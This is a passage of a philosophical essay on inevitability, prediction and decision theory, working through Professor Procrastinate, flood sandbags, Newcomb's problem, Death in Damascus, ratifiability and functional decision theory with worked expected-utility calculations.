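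She prefers an account based on ignorance, on which we seem free partly because our evidence leaves open what we will decide. It resembles Kapitan's account in the last section, and she doesn't try to defend it in full. Her version requires only that each option be a serious possibility, so Tamsin can deliberate about going to bed even if she thinks it 70% likely that she will. If Tamsin hears from a reliable source that she will go to bed and fully believes it, Velleman and Joyce think she can still sensibly deliberate about it, but on the ignorance account she can't. She may still be able to do otherwise, though. As Hájek points out, someone who is certain that she will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white.

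### Announcing a forecast

Some people react to a forecast by doing the opposite. The French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle and so, in a deterministic universe, could predict everything. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if such an intelligence had to reveal its forecast to a device designed to act against any forecast of its behaviour. A simple example is a device with two lamps that is told which one it will light and then lights the other.

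Let f(x) be what someone would do if she were told that she would do x. A forecast of x is true when announced only if f(x) = x. Tamsin's evening might go in any of these ways:

| How she responds to forecasts | Told "bed" | Told "read" | Which forecast would be true if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what she expects to do | Goes to bed | Reads | Either |
| Ignores them and wants to sleep | Goes to bed | Goes to bed | Only "bed" |
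| Defies them | Reads | Goes to bed | Neither |

If someone choosing between two actions always does the opposite of what she is told she will do, even a predictor who knows exactly how she responds can't truthfully tell her which one she will choose. This doesn't show that determinism is false. The predictor could still write a correct forecast and seal it in an envelope, or tell someone who will keep it secret.

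Ismael also gives a physical reason why nobody inside the world could be a perfect predictor. As Marques reports it, the structure of space-time prevents an oracle whose prophecy helps cause what happens from getting all the information that an infallible prediction requires. No signal travels faster than light, so the outcome may be influenced by some events that the oracle can't learn of in time. In a later talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel* (2024), Ismael extended the conclusion to every physical theory. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a similar limit, that we can't always predict what free agents will do, even if we have full information about them and their situation and they don't decide at random. A defiant Tamsin who hears the forecast would be an example.

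Now suppose that a forecaster tells the Londoner "you will die in tonight's raid", and that he is always right, even about what people do after hearing him. She would like to prove him wrong. If a small bomb were coming and his warning would send her to a safe shelter, the forecast would be false, so he could not have made it. His forecast must therefore be true in some other way:

- A large bomb is coming, and it will kill her wherever she goes.
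- A small bomb is coming, and she will try to escape but go to the wrong place.
- A small bomb is coming, and she will stay at the table, perhaps because the forecast has made her give up.

Her death is strongly inevitable only in the large-bomb case. If she stays because she has given up, her death may not be inevitable in either sense, and her resignation helps cause it. So she cannot infer from even an infallible forecast that E will happen that nothing she could do would prevent it.

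Real forecasters usually know something about the bombs but little about how she will respond. Their warnings should change her credences about the bombs, and she can then compare going and staying as before. If she is certain that the forecast already takes her response into account, decision theories disagree about what she should do.

### Professor Procrastinate

Levi does not object to predicting one's own *later* choices, but such predictions raise a different problem. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine that Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declined, someone else would review the book.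 Jackson and Pargetter ask whether he should accept.

Let A be "he accepts" and W be "he writes the review". Then A □→ not-W is true, although he is able to accept and write, just as the hotel guest would fail if he tried but is able to take the clear staircase. We can give the outcomes illustrative values:

| What he does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes | 10 |
| Declines | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write | 0 |

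Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, judge accepting by what would happen if he accepted. That has a value of 0, so they say he should decline. Possibilists say he should accept, because the best course open to him begins with accepting. If we replace the counterfactual with a chance p that he would write the review after accepting, actualists can compare 10p with 5 and say he should accept only if p is above ½. For possibilists, p makes no difference as long as he is able to write the review.

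Possibilists complain that actualism excuses Professor Procrastinate from a duty to accept and write a book review because of his own laziness. Actualists answer that if he accepts, as possibilists advise, he will not write the review, which is the worst outcome. But actualism also implies, as Jackson and Pargetter grant, that he ought to accept and write, because that is the best thing he can do, yet ought not to accept. They can explain this oddity by saying that the two judgements compare different options, but many philosophers find it hard to believe that someone ought to do two things together and ought not to do the first.

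An editor who knows him well should take his laziness into account and ask someone else, but it is less clear that he should treat it as a fixed fact himself. When the time comes to write, his record is no excuse for not writing, just as the Londoner's record is no reason to ignore the siren. But on the day he answers the invitation, he can only plan to write next month's review, so some philosophers ask what he could ensure by deciding now. He should accept and firmly resolve to write the review if that would get it written, and decline if no resolution would last. This seems the most useful advice for him, because it treats his later choices as fixed only where no decision he can make now would change them.

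Procrastinate and the hotel guest can both truly say "if I tried, I would fail", at least if trying to get the review written starts with accepting the invitation. Each can also do something that would work. But Procrastinate knows the right measures, which are to accept the invitation, read the book and write the review, so clause 3 of the definition is false in his case and his failure is not weakly inevitable. The guest would probably survive if someone told him which staircase was clear, but explaining to Procrastinate how to write a review would achieve nothing. An early deadline or a co-author who nags him would help more. If he tends to defy forecasts, the editor could also try telling him that he will never write it.

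## How decision theories use conditionals about acts

Professor Procrastinate knows what would happen if he accepted the invitation, but someone facing a threat is usually unsure which conditionals about her acts are true. She therefore has to weight the possible outcomes of each act by how likely she thinks they are. Decision theorists disagree about which credences she should use as weights.

To evaluate an act, an agent needs to consider how likely each outcome is if she performs it, rather than how likely it is overall. *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* (Fusco 2022) gives an example in which Calliope can bet a dollar at even odds that Otto will win his tennis match. Seeing her bet on him makes Otto more confident, so he has a 70% chance of winning if she bets and a 40% chance if she doesn't. Calliope rarely bets and thinks it only 20% likely that she will today.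 Her credence that Otto will win is therefore (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.46, which makes the bet look bad. But if she bets, his chance is 70%, and she can expect to gain 40 cents. The 0.46 figure is lower because it includes the cases where she doesn't bet, which are irrelevant to how good betting would be.

### Two formulas

Richard Jeffrey's formula avoids this mistake by weighting each state of the world by her credence in it *given* the act:

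V(a) = the sum, over all states s, of Cr(s | a) × (utility of a in s)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest V. V is usually explained as measuring how much one would welcome the news that one had performed the act.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper's formula, from 1978, uses her credence in a counterfactual:

U(a) = the sum, over all states s, of Cr(a □→ s) × (utility of a in s)

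This version of causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the highest U. Stalnaker suggested the idea in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard regrets that he and Harper credited Stalnaker only in a footnote.

By both formulas, Calliope should bet, because her betting improves Otto's play. The formulas can give different results when an act is a sign of something it does not affect. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis praised Jeffrey's theory as simple and powerful, but he thought it led people to manage the news about things outside their control. Gallow quotes this complaint in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*.

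### Sandbags

Suppose that a river is rising. A flood would cost a householder 100, and laying sandbags would cost her 5. She takes three possibilities seriously:

| Possibility | Credence | Sandbags | No sandbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house floods whatever she does | 0.5 | −105 | −100 |
| The house floods only without sandbags | 0.2 | −5 | −100 |
| The house stays dry whatever she does | 0.3 | −5 | 0 |

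Her credence in "if I laid sandbags, the house would flood" is 0.5, and her credence in "if I didn't, the house would flood" is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. So:

U(sandbags) = 0.5(−105) + 0.5(−5) = −55  
U(no sandbags) = 0.7(−100) + 0.3(0) = −70

CDT tells her to lay the sandbags. If the flood is strongly inevitable, it costs her 100 whichever she does, so that part of the calculation cancels:

U(sandbags) − U(no sandbags) = 100 × (credence that the house floods only without sandbags) − 5

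Sandbags are therefore worth laying whenever that credence is above 5/100, even if she is 90% sure the house will flood whatever she does. If she also thought the sandbags might *cause* a flood, perhaps by diverting water into the cellar, she would have to subtract her credence in that possibility before multiplying by 100.

Lewis's version of CDT starts from possibilities like those in the table, which he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific claim about how the things a person cares about do and don't depend causally on her present actions. To evaluate an act, she weights its value under each hypothesis by her credence in that hypothesis and adds the results. She uses the same weights for every act because nothing she does affects which hypothesis is true. For the sandbags this gives 0.5(−105) + 0.2(−5) + 0.3(−5) = −55, as before.

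By contrast, CDT can recommend acting when a flood is weakly inevitable. Suppose water is certain to come in by either the front door or the back, she thinks the two equally likely, and she has enough sandbags for only one. Blocking either door has a U of 0.5(−105) + 0.5(−5) = −55, while doing nothing has a U of −100, so she should block one. Suppose also that the water is coming to the back, she would block the front out of habit, and she can't find out that this is a mistake. The flood is then weakly inevitable, but CDT still recommends blocking a door because its recommendations depend on her credences.

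She has to consider each door separately, just as the hotel guest has to consider each staircase. If she treated "try to keep the water out" as a single option, and a reliable neighbour told her that she would fail if she tried, trying would have a U of −105 and she might give up.

### What "causal" means

The name "causal decision theory" can mislead. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argues that causes and counterfactuals sometimes diverge, and that rational choice depends on the counterfactuals. In one of his cases, which Gallow discusses, you want a window broken and someone else's rock is already flying towards it. If you threw yours, it would knock the other rock aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the window to break, but it would break anyway, so throwing is a waste of effort. Similarly, Fischer and Ravizza's Sam caused a death that was strongly inevitable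 for him.

Gallow agrees about the window but thinks Hedden doesn't really disagree with the founders of causal decision theory, because they were interested in what a person's choice *influences*, and your choice doesn't influence whether the window breaks. Gibbard would prefer to drop the word "causal", because some of the relevant conditionals are not about causes. For example, if you nodded, you would be indicating agreement, but the nod wouldn't cause you to indicate it.

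### When acting is a bad sign

Now suppose that people mostly lay sandbags when a flood is going to be severe. The householder's credences then differ depending on which act she supposes she will perform:

| | Floods whatever she does | Floods only without sandbags | Dry whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given that she lays sandbags | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Given that she doesn't | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

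If she thinks it 50% likely that she will lay them, these average out to the credences she had before. So U is still −55 with sandbags and −70 without. But Jeffrey's formula gives:

V(sandbags) = 0.8(−105) + 0.2(−5) = −85  
V(no sandbags) = 0.5(−100) + 0.5(0) = −50

EDT therefore seems to recommend that she leave the sandbags in the shed. Learning that she had left them there would be good news, because it would suggest a mild flood, but leaving them there would not lower the river.

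Gibbard thinks that EDT goes wrong by breaking what he calls the proper comparability dictum: when we compare two acts, we should use the same credences about the relevant facts for both. There are three sets of credences that she might use here, and sandbags come out ahead on each of them:

| Credences used for both acts | Sandbags | No sandbags |
|---|---|---|
| Her present ones | −55 | −70 |
| Those she has given that she lays sandbags | −85 | −90 |
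| Those she has given that she doesn't | −25 | −50 |

EDT compares the −85 in the middle row with the −50 in the bottom row. Gibbard admits that the dictum doesn't persuade everyone. A committed evidentialist will say that different acts give her different evidence, and that she should evaluate each act given all the evidence she would have if she performed it.

### What she already knows

A less combative evidentialist can deny that EDT gives the bad advice. People lay sandbags before severe floods because they have seen the river or heard the forecast, and are worried. The householder has seen the river too, and she knows how worried she is. Once she takes this into account, the fact that she lays sandbags tells her nothing more about the flood. If T is what she knows about her own reasons, then for each possibility K in the table:

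Cr(K | sandbags and T) = Cr(K | no sandbags and T) = Cr(K | T)

Suppose that nearly everyone who is worried lays sandbags and nearly everyone who is calm doesn't. If she is worried, her credences will be close to those in the middle row of the last table, whichever act she considers. According to EDT, laying sandbags then has an expected value of about −85 and not laying them −90, so she should lay them. If she is calm, the values are about −25 and −50, so she should still lay them.

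This is the "tickle" defence, which Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces to Jeffrey and Ellery Eells. The name comes from imagined cases in which whatever causes an act first produces a feeling that the agent can notice. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* explains that Eells argued, without relying on a special feeling, that EDT gives correct advice to anyone who keeps track of her own beliefs and desires while she deliberates. In one version, she calculates the value of each act, inclines tentatively towards one, and treats that inclination as evidence too.

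This defence seems right for floods, because what people see and think explains the link between sandbags and severe floods. But it assumes that people know their own reasons well. If a fall in air pressure made people restless and inclined to carry heavy things, without their knowing why, laying sandbags could still be evidence of a storm. Laying them might then be irrational according to EDT but not CDT.

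### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor who is nearly always right has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, or left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

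Suppose that she is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Then, in dollars:

V(opaque box only) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000  
V(both boxes) = (0.01 × 1,000,000) + 1,000 = 11,000

EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, and would do so even if she were right just 51% of the time. For CDT, let p be your credence that the million is there:

U(opaque box only) = 1,000,000p  
U(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

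Taking both is better by $1,000, whatever p is.

The calculation of U assumes that the contents of the opaque box are fixed whatever you do. If the million is there, that is strongly inevitable for you, and if the box is empty, that is too. Nothing here corresponds to the possibility that the house floods only without sandbags. For the causal decision theorist, giving up the $1,000 is like paying for sandbags that you know will make no difference, so the dominance reasoning that misled the Londoner is sound here.

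Critics disputed these counterfactuals as soon as Gibbard and Harper's theory appeared. Imagine that the predictor is infallible and that you took both boxes and got $1,000. Gallow thinks that many of us can hear each of the following as true:

- If you had taken one box, she would have predicted that, so you would have got $1 million.
- If you had taken one box, she would still have predicted that you would take both, so you would have got nothing.

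The conditional "If you took only one box, you would get the million" is a backtracking counterfactual. If we used such conditionals in the formula for U, taking one box would be worth $1 million and taking both would be worth $1,000, so CDT would agree with EDT.

*Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that ordinary English rules out the backtracking reading. A man who insists on eight hours' sleep can truly say that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. But the paper allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate which reading they mean. They then need a reason for choosing by counterfactuals that hold the past fixed, and the usual reason is that these show what the chooser controls. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst argues that people attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer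 to EDT than it first appears, or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals.

Other defenders of taking one box grant that the contents are fixed. They point out that people who take one box nearly always leave as millionaires, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the millionaires had a full box in front of them and could have left with $1,000 more. (Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, but because it treats the prediction as depending on the chooser's decision procedure.)

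The tickle defence can lead evidentialists to take both boxes. *Newcomb's Problem* points out that EDT and CDT agree if your act gives you no new information about the prediction. For example, if the predictor relied on a personality test and you remember your answers, then before you choose, you can estimate what she predicted, and your choice won't change the estimate. EDT recommends one box only if the choice is still good evidence after you have accounted for everything you know about yourself. Whether it could be depends on how the predictor makes her prediction, which the usual story leaves out.

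### Outcomes that depend on chance

Gibbard and Harper's formula also has trouble with chance. In Gallow's example, someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose $99 on heads and $100 on tails. But on Lewis's view of counterfactuals, "if I took the bet, the coin would land heads" and "if I took the bet, it would land tails" are both false, just as it was false that the hotel guest would guess the wrong staircase. If you are sure of this, your credence in each is zero, so the formula gives the bet a U of zero and rates it no worse than refusing.

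Gibbard and Harper avoided the problem by assuming conditional excluded middle, which makes the credences for heads and tails add up to 1. This assumption is not enough if, as Stalnaker thought, it can be indeterminate which of the two conditionals is true, because the formula requires a definite fact about how the coin would land.

Lewis thought the objection was decisive but easy to answer. Fusco's earlier paper, *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2017), explains that Lewis replaced conditionals about outcomes with conditionals about chances. "If I took the bet, the chance of heads would be 50%" is true, so the bet is worth −$99.50. The same method works for sandbags that might burst. If the householder is sure that they would cut the chance of a flood from 70% to 50%, her options are again worth −55 and −70, even if there is no fact about whether the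 house *would* flood.

Joyce doubts that there is always a fact even about what the chances would be. Suppose you had one more child than you ever will. Joyce thinks there is no answer to what her chance of becoming a dentist would be. His formula lets people have credences about what would happen without assuming that each matches a definite chance.

### Using the credences one will have afterwards

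If the householder lays the sandbags, she will learn something about how bad the flood is likely to be. Unless she already knew this from her own worry, her credence that the house would flood with sandbags rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Using this better-informed figure from the start, and treating every act the same way, turns U into V, although it may seem sensible.

Gibbard and Harper proved this in 1978, and Fusco, who calls it the collapse lemma, has worked out what it means for CDT. The proof has three steps:

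1. By the definition of conditional credence, Cr(a □→ s | a) = Cr((a □→ s) and a) / Cr(a).
2. If she does a, the actual world is the closest world in which she does it. So, when a is true, a □→ s is true if and only if s is true. We can therefore replace "(a □→ s) and a" with "s and a".
3. So Cr(a □→ s | a) = Cr(s and a) / Cr(a) = Cr(s | a).

The last expression is the weight in Jeffrey's formula. If the householder judges each act by what she would think after deciding on it, she gets −85 for laying sandbags and −50 for leaving them, which match EDT's values. Fusco shows that the same result holds for Lewis's conditionals about chances.

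The assumption in step 2 also led to the odd verdict on the hotel guest who guessed wrong. Fusco suspects this part of the theory of counterfactuals is at fault. She thinks people can tell the difference, both before and after an act, between causing something and merely giving a sign of it, and the lemma seems to remove that difference.

The lemma matters because of an objection Andy Egan raised in 2007. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant, which she wants to do only if she would hit him. She knows of a brain lesion that makes people murderous and ruins their aim. She thinks she probably doesn't have it and probably won't shoot, so she is confident that she would hit him if she shot. According to CDT, she should shoot. But if she shot, she would conclude that she has the lesion and will miss. Egan thinks she shouldn't shoot, and that in such cases people should use the causal beliefs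 they expect to have after acting.

Egan also thinks that we should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But the collapse lemma implies that, under a rule that always used those later beliefs, we should take only one box. Egan offers Mary's case mainly as an objection to CDT, so he need not defend that rule, but he needs another way to distinguish her case from Newcomb's problem.

Causal decision theorists still have to explain why Mary should ignore what she is going to learn. Fusco illustrates the problem with a case in which Mary posts a bomb instead. The bomb is worth 1,000 to her if it reaches the tyrant and −1,000 if it reaches a stranger, and the lesion makes people muddle addresses. Mary is 90% sure that she would get the address right, so posting it has a U of 800. Once she has posted it, her confidence falls to 25% and the expected value to −500. She will then pay 100 to have someone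 intercept the parcel. This leaves her with −100, when she could have had 0 by staying at home.

Fusco replies that we should trust our later credences only if they rest on better evidence, and evidence that we choose to produce may not be better. A messenger with a good record is reliable because he has sent only signals that he believed. If he starts choosing signals for some other reason, such as a bribe, his record is no longer a reason to trust them. Similarly, a person who takes both boxes sends herself a sign that the opaque box is empty, but she does so to get the extra $1,000, not because she thinks the box is empty. This reply seems weaker for Mary, because if the lesion makes people shoot, her shooting is a symptom of it whatever she takes her reasons to be.

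Gibbard objects that Egan's approach breaks the comparability dictum, since it judges shooting by one set of beliefs and not shooting by another. He and Harper pointed out in 1978 that the collapse affects only the act a person has decided on. Once the householder has decided to lay sandbags, the U of laying them is −85, the same as its V, but the U of leaving them in the shed is −90, not −50. She is still content with her decision, whereas Mary, once she has decided to shoot, would rather not shoot.

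## Death in Damascus: when every attempt to escape is foreseen

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) had already described a simpler case than Mary's in which deciding on an act makes it look like the wrong one. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. Terrified, the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night. The next day Death knocks on his door there and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew he was to find him in Aleppo.

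Philosophers know the case as *Death in Damascus*, but the story is much older. Somerset Maugham told a version in his play *Sheppey*, in which a servant flees from Baghdad to Samarra, and John O'Hara used it as the epigraph to his 1934 novel *Appointment in Samarra*.

Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by adding an appointment book. Death fills it in weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions of where people will be. A person dies if and only if the book correctly lists the city he is in that day. The man knows all this, and knows the book has an entry for him for tomorrow. For simplicity, suppose Death is never wrong and the man can only stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo.

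### Whether staying put is an attempt

Suppose first that the book says Aleppo, as in the story, and hold what it says fixed. The man would live if he stayed, so some act would prevent his death. If he tried to escape, he would ride to Aleppo and die. As with Oedipus, the attempt would help to cause what he feared. Only Death has read the book, so the man can't find out which city is safe. His death therefore meets all three clauses of weak inevitability.

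The man doesn't know which city the book names because he doesn't know where he will be. Since Death is never wrong, he could infer one from the other. If he became certain that he would go to Aleppo, he could infer that Damascus was safe. But if he then stayed in Damascus, he would have been wrong about where he was going, and the book would have named Damascus all along. Asking Death wouldn't help either. The man would do the opposite of what he was told, like Tamsin when she defies forecasts, so Death could not tell him the truth.

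Now suppose that the man stays in Damascus and the book says Damascus. He would have lived if he had gone to Aleppo. The second clause asks what would have happened if he had tried to escape, and the answer depends on whether staying put counts as trying:

- If he stayed because he thought Death would expect him to run, he did try to escape, and he chose the wrong way. His death was weakly inevitable.
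- If he stayed because he had given up, he did not try. If trying would have meant riding to Aleppo, he would have tried and lived, so his death was not inevitable in either sense.

So whether he tried to escape depends on his reason for staying. If two men stayed in the same house on the same night, death would be weakly inevitable only for the one who stayed in the hope of outwitting Death.

Given that Death never makes a mistake, it sounds wrong to say that the other man would have lived if he had made an effort. Anyone who finds it wrong is probably letting what Death wrote in the book vary with the man's choice. If he had tried, Death would have foreseen it and written "Aleppo". This is a backtracking counterfactual, and if we evaluate the men's options by such conditionals, neither had a way out.

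### Each city looks better once he has chosen the other

Let the man's life be worth 100 and his death 0, and let the journey to Aleppo cost 1:

| | Book says Aleppo | Book says Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 99 |
| Stay in Damascus | 100 | 0 |

CDT weights the columns by his credence in each entry, and uses the same weights for both acts. Let p be his credence that he will go. Because he is sure that Death has predicted him correctly, p is also his credence that the book says Aleppo. So:

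U(Aleppo) = p(−1) + (1 − p)(99) = 100(1 − p) − 1  
U(Damascus) = 100p

| p | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 69 | 30 |
| 0.495 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 |

CDT recommends going if he expects to stay and staying if he expects to go. Gibbard and Harper wrote that "thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other". The two options tie only when p = 0.495.

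The trouble arises even with an imperfect predictor. If Death is right 60% of the time, whichever city the man chooses, his credence that the book says Aleppo is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), and the options tie at p = 0.475. Levi would object that a deliberator should have no credence p about what he will do. But then the man could have no credence about the book either, and CDT needs that credence to compare the options.

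### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test relevant to such cases in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes it as an equilibrium concept. In causal terms, an act is *ratifiable* if no other act looks better on the supposition that one has decided on it. Laying the sandbags passes because the householder is still content with it once she has decided. Neither option passes in Damascus. If the man has decided to go, going is worth −1 and staying is worth 100. If he has decided to stay, staying is worth 0 and going is worth 99.

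If a rational act has to be ratifiable, the man can't act rationally. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, reports that Gibbard and Harper thought instability was the correct verdict because neither choice is ratifiable. *Decisions in dynamic settings* (1986) instead counts an unratifiable option as rational in one version of the case.

An example by Anil Gupta, which Harper discusses in his chapter of *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, suggests that we shouldn't insist on ratifiability. Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would usually be better off with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers would usually be better off with cigars. Both groups would be worst off not smoking, while nonsmokers are best off as they are. Not smoking is the only ratifiable option. But if Samantha finds herself deciding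 on cigars, she has excellent reason to think that not smoking would be her worst option.

The man in Damascus might look for a ratifiable option by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose the journey is free, he thinks the two cities equally likely to be in the book, and he has a fair coin whose fall Death can't predict. Deciding to follow the coin gives him no evidence about which city is in the book, and so no reason to change his mind. Game theorists, who would treat Death as an opponent, recommend the same thing. But as Gibbard pointed out in 1992, while the man is committed to the coin, going straight to either city looks exactly as good as tossing it, so he has no positive reason to toss. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, considers various ways to justify choosing at random and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult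 consequences.

### Deliberating until the options tie

Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process that changes the deliberator's beliefs. For the man in Damascus it might go like this:

1. He starts out fairly sure that he will stay, with p = 0.1.
2. He calculates that going is worth 89 and staying 10.
3. He expects to do what looks best to him, so he raises p, though not all the way to 1.
4. Death would have foreseen this, so he also raises his credence that the book says Aleppo. Then he calculates again.

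At p = 0.3 going still looks better, by 69 to 30, so he raises p further. If he adjusts p continuously, at a rate proportional to the difference between the two utilities, then for some positive constant k:

dp/dt = k(U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus)) = k(99 − 200p)

This is positive when p is below 0.495 and negative when p is above it, so he ends up at the tie wherever he starts. In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Skyrms proves that continuous deliberation settles like this in problems like Death in Damascus. Deliberation in larger steps may not settle. If the man became certain of the better-looking option after each calculation, p would jump between 0 and 1 forever. Sona Ghosh ran Joyce's version of Mary's problem on a computer for the same chapter. She found that under one rule for revising credences, the credence kept jumping between two values until she made each step smaller than the last.

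Joyce thinks a rational person has to go through something like this. The result of the man's first calculation is readily available evidence about where Death will be. Joyce compares ignoring such evidence to playing blackjack without looking at one's own face-down card.

But reaching the tie doesn't settle which city the man should go to. *Dynamic deliberation* suggests that his final credences are the best estimate of what he would do if he had to choose while still undecided. Frank Arntzenius tentatively held that decision theory evaluates only these credences, not the act that follows. Joyce says that the man may pick either city, since he now considers both equally good.

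The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that every problem can be solved by deliberating until one is unsure what one will do. Suppose that Death is right only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister will kill the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. He should surely commit to one of the cities, which gives him a 40% chance of survival, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

### Paying for a coin

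Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out in detail a different objection, which Arif Ahmed raised in 2014. In this version, the journey is free, and a merchant offers to sell the man a coin toss that will decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether he will buy the toss but not how the coin will land. He is certain to die if he doesn't buy it, but has a 50% chance of living if he does.

Let the toss cost 1, and let q be his credence that the book says Aleppo:

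U(Aleppo) = 100(1 − q)  
U(Damascus) = 100q  
U(coin) = ½ × 100(1 − q) + ½ × 100q − 1 = 49

Under CDT, the values of the two cities always add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. The coin is worth less than 50 however little it costs, so CDT never recommends it. EDT does recommend it, because under EDT the coin is worth 49 and each city is worth 0.

Joyce defends the refusal. The man knows that he will die in whichever city he picks and that he would survive in the other, but he cannot tell before he picks which city that will be. At the tie he gives each city an even chance of being safe, so Joyce thinks he would be paying for a chance he already has. Harper, who has long defended CDT, finds this persuasive enough to consider giving up ratifiability as a requirement. But he says he would still be unwilling to pick either city if he were sure Death was perfectly reliable.

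I share Harper's reluctance. The man is certain throughout that he will die if he doesn't buy the coin, and Joyce's reply doesn't make him less certain. Joyce says only that there is a city where the man would have been safe, and the man knows he won't go there.

Joyce does think he should pay if he gets the offer before he faces the choice between the cities. At that stage he can only predict his later choice, and he predicts that it will kill him. So under CDT, whether he should buy the coin can depend on when he gets the offer.

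Lu defends CDT by arguing that the story needs some explanation of how Death can foresee everything the man does but not how a coin lands, and that once we supply one, it is no longer clear that the man should buy. By contrast, Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT and Ahmed's cases support EDT, and he proposes a new account meant to handle both.

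### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In FDT, a person decides by following a procedure, and the same procedure can operate in more than one place. Two calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336 because they are computing the same sum, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, if Death predicts the man's choice by working through the man's own decision procedure, the prediction and the choice are results of the same calculation. Under FDT, he should choose as if he were determining the result of that calculation everywhere it takes place.

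The formula is the one for CDT with a different if-clause:

F(a) = the sum, over all states s, of Cr(my procedure outputs a □→ s) × (utility of a in s)

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, apply this to the man's problem. If his procedure output "go", Death would have written "Aleppo", and he would die there after paying for the journey. If it output "stay", Death would have written "Damascus", and he would die at home. So:

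F(Aleppo) = −1  
F(Damascus) = 0

He should stay and save the fare. If someone offers him Ahmed's coin, then according to FDT he should buy it, since the coin is worth 49 and each city is worth 0.

EDT gives the same values for a different reason. Given that he goes, the man is certain that the book lists Aleppo, and given that he stays, he is certain that it lists Damascus. EDT uses these conditional credences regardless of why the book matches his choice, whereas FDT counts the match only because the prediction depends on his decision procedure.

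The difference matters in a case that Levinstein and Soares call XOR Blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

- she has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- she has termites, and she will not pay.

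Once the letter has arrived, she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses, so according to EDT she should pay. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If she is the kind of person who would refuse, she loses $1 million when the house has termites and nothing when it doesn't. If she is the kind who would pay, she also loses $1 million when the house has termites, because the letter doesn't come, and she loses $1,000 when it doesn't have them. According to both FDT and CDT, she should refuse.

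In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree that EDT is flawed but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, since rivals such as FDT also recommend taking one box.

The tickle defence also complicates EDT's answer in Damascus. If the man keeps track of which way he is leaning, he may come to think that his act will give him no further evidence about the book. V then equals U, and EDT becomes as unstable as CDT. Huttegger uses Skyrms's model of deliberation to reconcile the two theories in this way, and in Newcomb's problem the method always leads to taking both boxes. Khan shows that the method is less dependable in Damascus, where the outcome of deliberation can depend on exactly how the man's growing self-knowledge weakens the link between his act and the book. In many cases, an evidentialist who deliberates this way settles firmly on one city while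 a causalist remains undecided.

### The same death, avoidable or inevitable

CDT and FDT agree about what will happen to the man if he has no coin. He will die, and he knows it. They disagree about which conditionals he should use to compare his options:

| | If he went to Aleppo | If he stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book says Aleppo whatever he does | Dies | Lives |
| Book says Damascus whatever he does | Lives | Dies |
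| Book says whichever city he chooses | Dies | Dies |

For a causal decision theorist, one of the first two rows is correct, but the man doesn't know which. In both, some act would avert his death, so it is not strongly inevitable. It is weakly inevitable if he would try to escape in the wrong way. FDT uses the third row, in which he dies whatever he does, so on that theory the same death is strongly inevitable. To say which kind of inevitability this is, we must first decide whether the book may vary with his choice.

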